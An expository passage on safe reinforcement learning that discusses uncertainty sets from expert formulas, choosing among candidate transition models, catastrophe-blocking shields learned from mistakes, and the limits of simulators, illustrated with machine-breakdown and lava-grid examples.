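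The method depends on correct formulas. If they are wrong, the restrictions may contradict each other and leave no possible parameters. With correct formulas this happens with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty set is good evidence of a mistake. But the data can only contradict a formula for something that somebody has tried. If a power surge can disable the fan and the switch together, tests of the separate parts will never reveal it, and the parameters will look consistent even though the limit of 0.0001 is wrong.

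### Choosing from a list of candidate kernels

Sometimes experts disagree about the whole model. In *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, Sun, Qi and Shen give the example of a hospital planning breast cancer screening, which might have one model from its own records, another from a national institute and a third from an international study. They assume that one of these models is right, and the planner learns which one as it acts.

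The process runs in episodes, each passing through a series of layers with their own states. At each layer, the planner finds the state-action pair with the most observations and drops every candidate model whose predictions for that pair are too far from the observed frequencies. It then plans against the worst of the remaining candidates. This requires no deliberate exploration, because wherever the agent goes, after $t$ episodes the most-visited pair in each layer has at least $t$ divided by the number of pairs in that layer as its visit count.

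The theorem assumes that if a candidate is within $u$ of the truth in L1 distance at one pair, it is within $cu$ at every other pair in the layer, for some constant $c$. A candidate that is badly wrong about a dangerous action is therefore also noticeably wrong about a harmless one, so data from familiar pairs can determine what happens at unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the operator has three candidate models. They predict that fast running carries a risk of 0, 0.05 and 0.2, and that a warning light will flicker during slow running with probability 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. Any two models' predictions for slow running differ by at least 0.4 in L1 distance. For 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and 95% confidence, the published threshold requires about 1,200 observations of slow running at the same point in an episode to tell the models apart. If the light flickers a tenth of the time, this matches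 the model in which fast running has no risk, so the operator can start running fast even though nobody has tried it before.

If all three models made the same predictions about slow running, as they did for the pessimistic agent in the previous section, the operator couldn't use the light to tell which model is right. The assumption rules this out, but it also rules out cases where the models agree about one pair in a layer and disagree about another. The machine doesn't strictly satisfy it, because all three models agree that a broken machine stays broken. The method still works as long as most of the operator's data comes from slow running, where the models differ.

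Sun and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 20 states, where it did better early on than a standard learning algorithm that had no list of candidates. The advantage shrank when they generated the candidates at random, so that the assumption might not hold. With ten random candidates, the robust planner was ahead for the first 400 episodes, but the standard algorithm was slightly better after 2,000. The tests measured how useful a list is for learning, but they couldn't measure whether it prevents disasters because the grid contained no permanent failures.

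### Making each mistake only once

Even with all this knowledge, an agent won't foresee every failure. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that an agent will make catastrophic mistakes and try to prevent it from repeating them. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic in some state, the agent adds the state and action to a table, which serves as a shield by blocking that action in that state from then on. Unlike the neural networks that forgot their early catastrophes, a table keeps every entry. Agents can also share the table, so a whole fleet of cars can avoid repeating one car's mistake.

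The number of catastrophes then can't exceed the number of catastrophic pairs, but finding them all may take a long time. If there are 1,000 kinds of accident, each with a one-in-a-million chance per trip, then after a million trips the fleet will have had about 630 kinds, with about 370 still to come. The cars have to observe the failures, as Cohen and Hutter said, but each kind only once. This doesn't help an operator with a single irreplaceable machine.

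In tests, an agent crossed a grid in which some squares might be covered with lava. It couldn't see the lava, only a signal showing which arrangement it faced. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible arrangements, most of them extremely rare. Only the agent with a shield reliably learned the best policy. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes, but only because they hardly moved. Ten agents sharing one shield learned about ten times faster than ten agents with separate shields.

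Shperberg and colleagues list three limiting assumptions: the states must be discrete, the table must fit in memory, and the agent must be told which action was the catastrophic one. The last is often the hardest to satisfy. A car may become certain to crash several seconds before it does, in which case barring the final action would be useless. They suggest running a simulator backwards from the accident to find the action that made it unavoidable, or asking experts to investigate, as they do after plane crashes.

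Chance makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. At a risk of 0.01, running the machine fast is the right choice, but the machine will eventually break down. A shield that barred each action after its first bad outcome would then force the operator to run slow forever.

### What a simulator can supply

In a simulator, failures cost nothing, but the simulated transitions still have to be right at the failures themselves.

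Suppose the builders of a simulator set the breakdown risk of running fast at 0.01 when the true risk is 0.05. After a million simulated fast steps and about 10,000 breakdowns, the operator estimates the risk at between 0.0098 and 0.0102. He expects a value of 16.81 from running fast but gets 10.26. More simulation only narrows his interval around the wrong number. His uncertainty set will be valid only if it allows for the builders' error as well as his own sampling error, and he can't measure the builders' error by running the simulator.

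He can limit the harm from simulator errors by using real data where they are easy to collect. If he allows the simulated risk to be wrong by up to 0.04, and uses his records of real machines to limit the risk of slow running to 0.005, he correctly runs the machine slow, as he did earlier with the same limits. But to justify the figure of 0.04, he needs some evidence about real machines running fast. Records of slow running can't provide it, because a simulator can reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about fast running.

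Simulators are more useful when their builders know the parts of a system better than the whole. If they have measured how often the fan and the switch fail, a simulation can show what happens when both fail at once, even if nobody listed that as a failure. Like the shared formulas, a simulation extends known rules to untested states, but it misses whatever those rules leave out. If it leaves out power surges, it will never produce the breakdowns they cause, and an agent trained on it won't learn how to recover from them.
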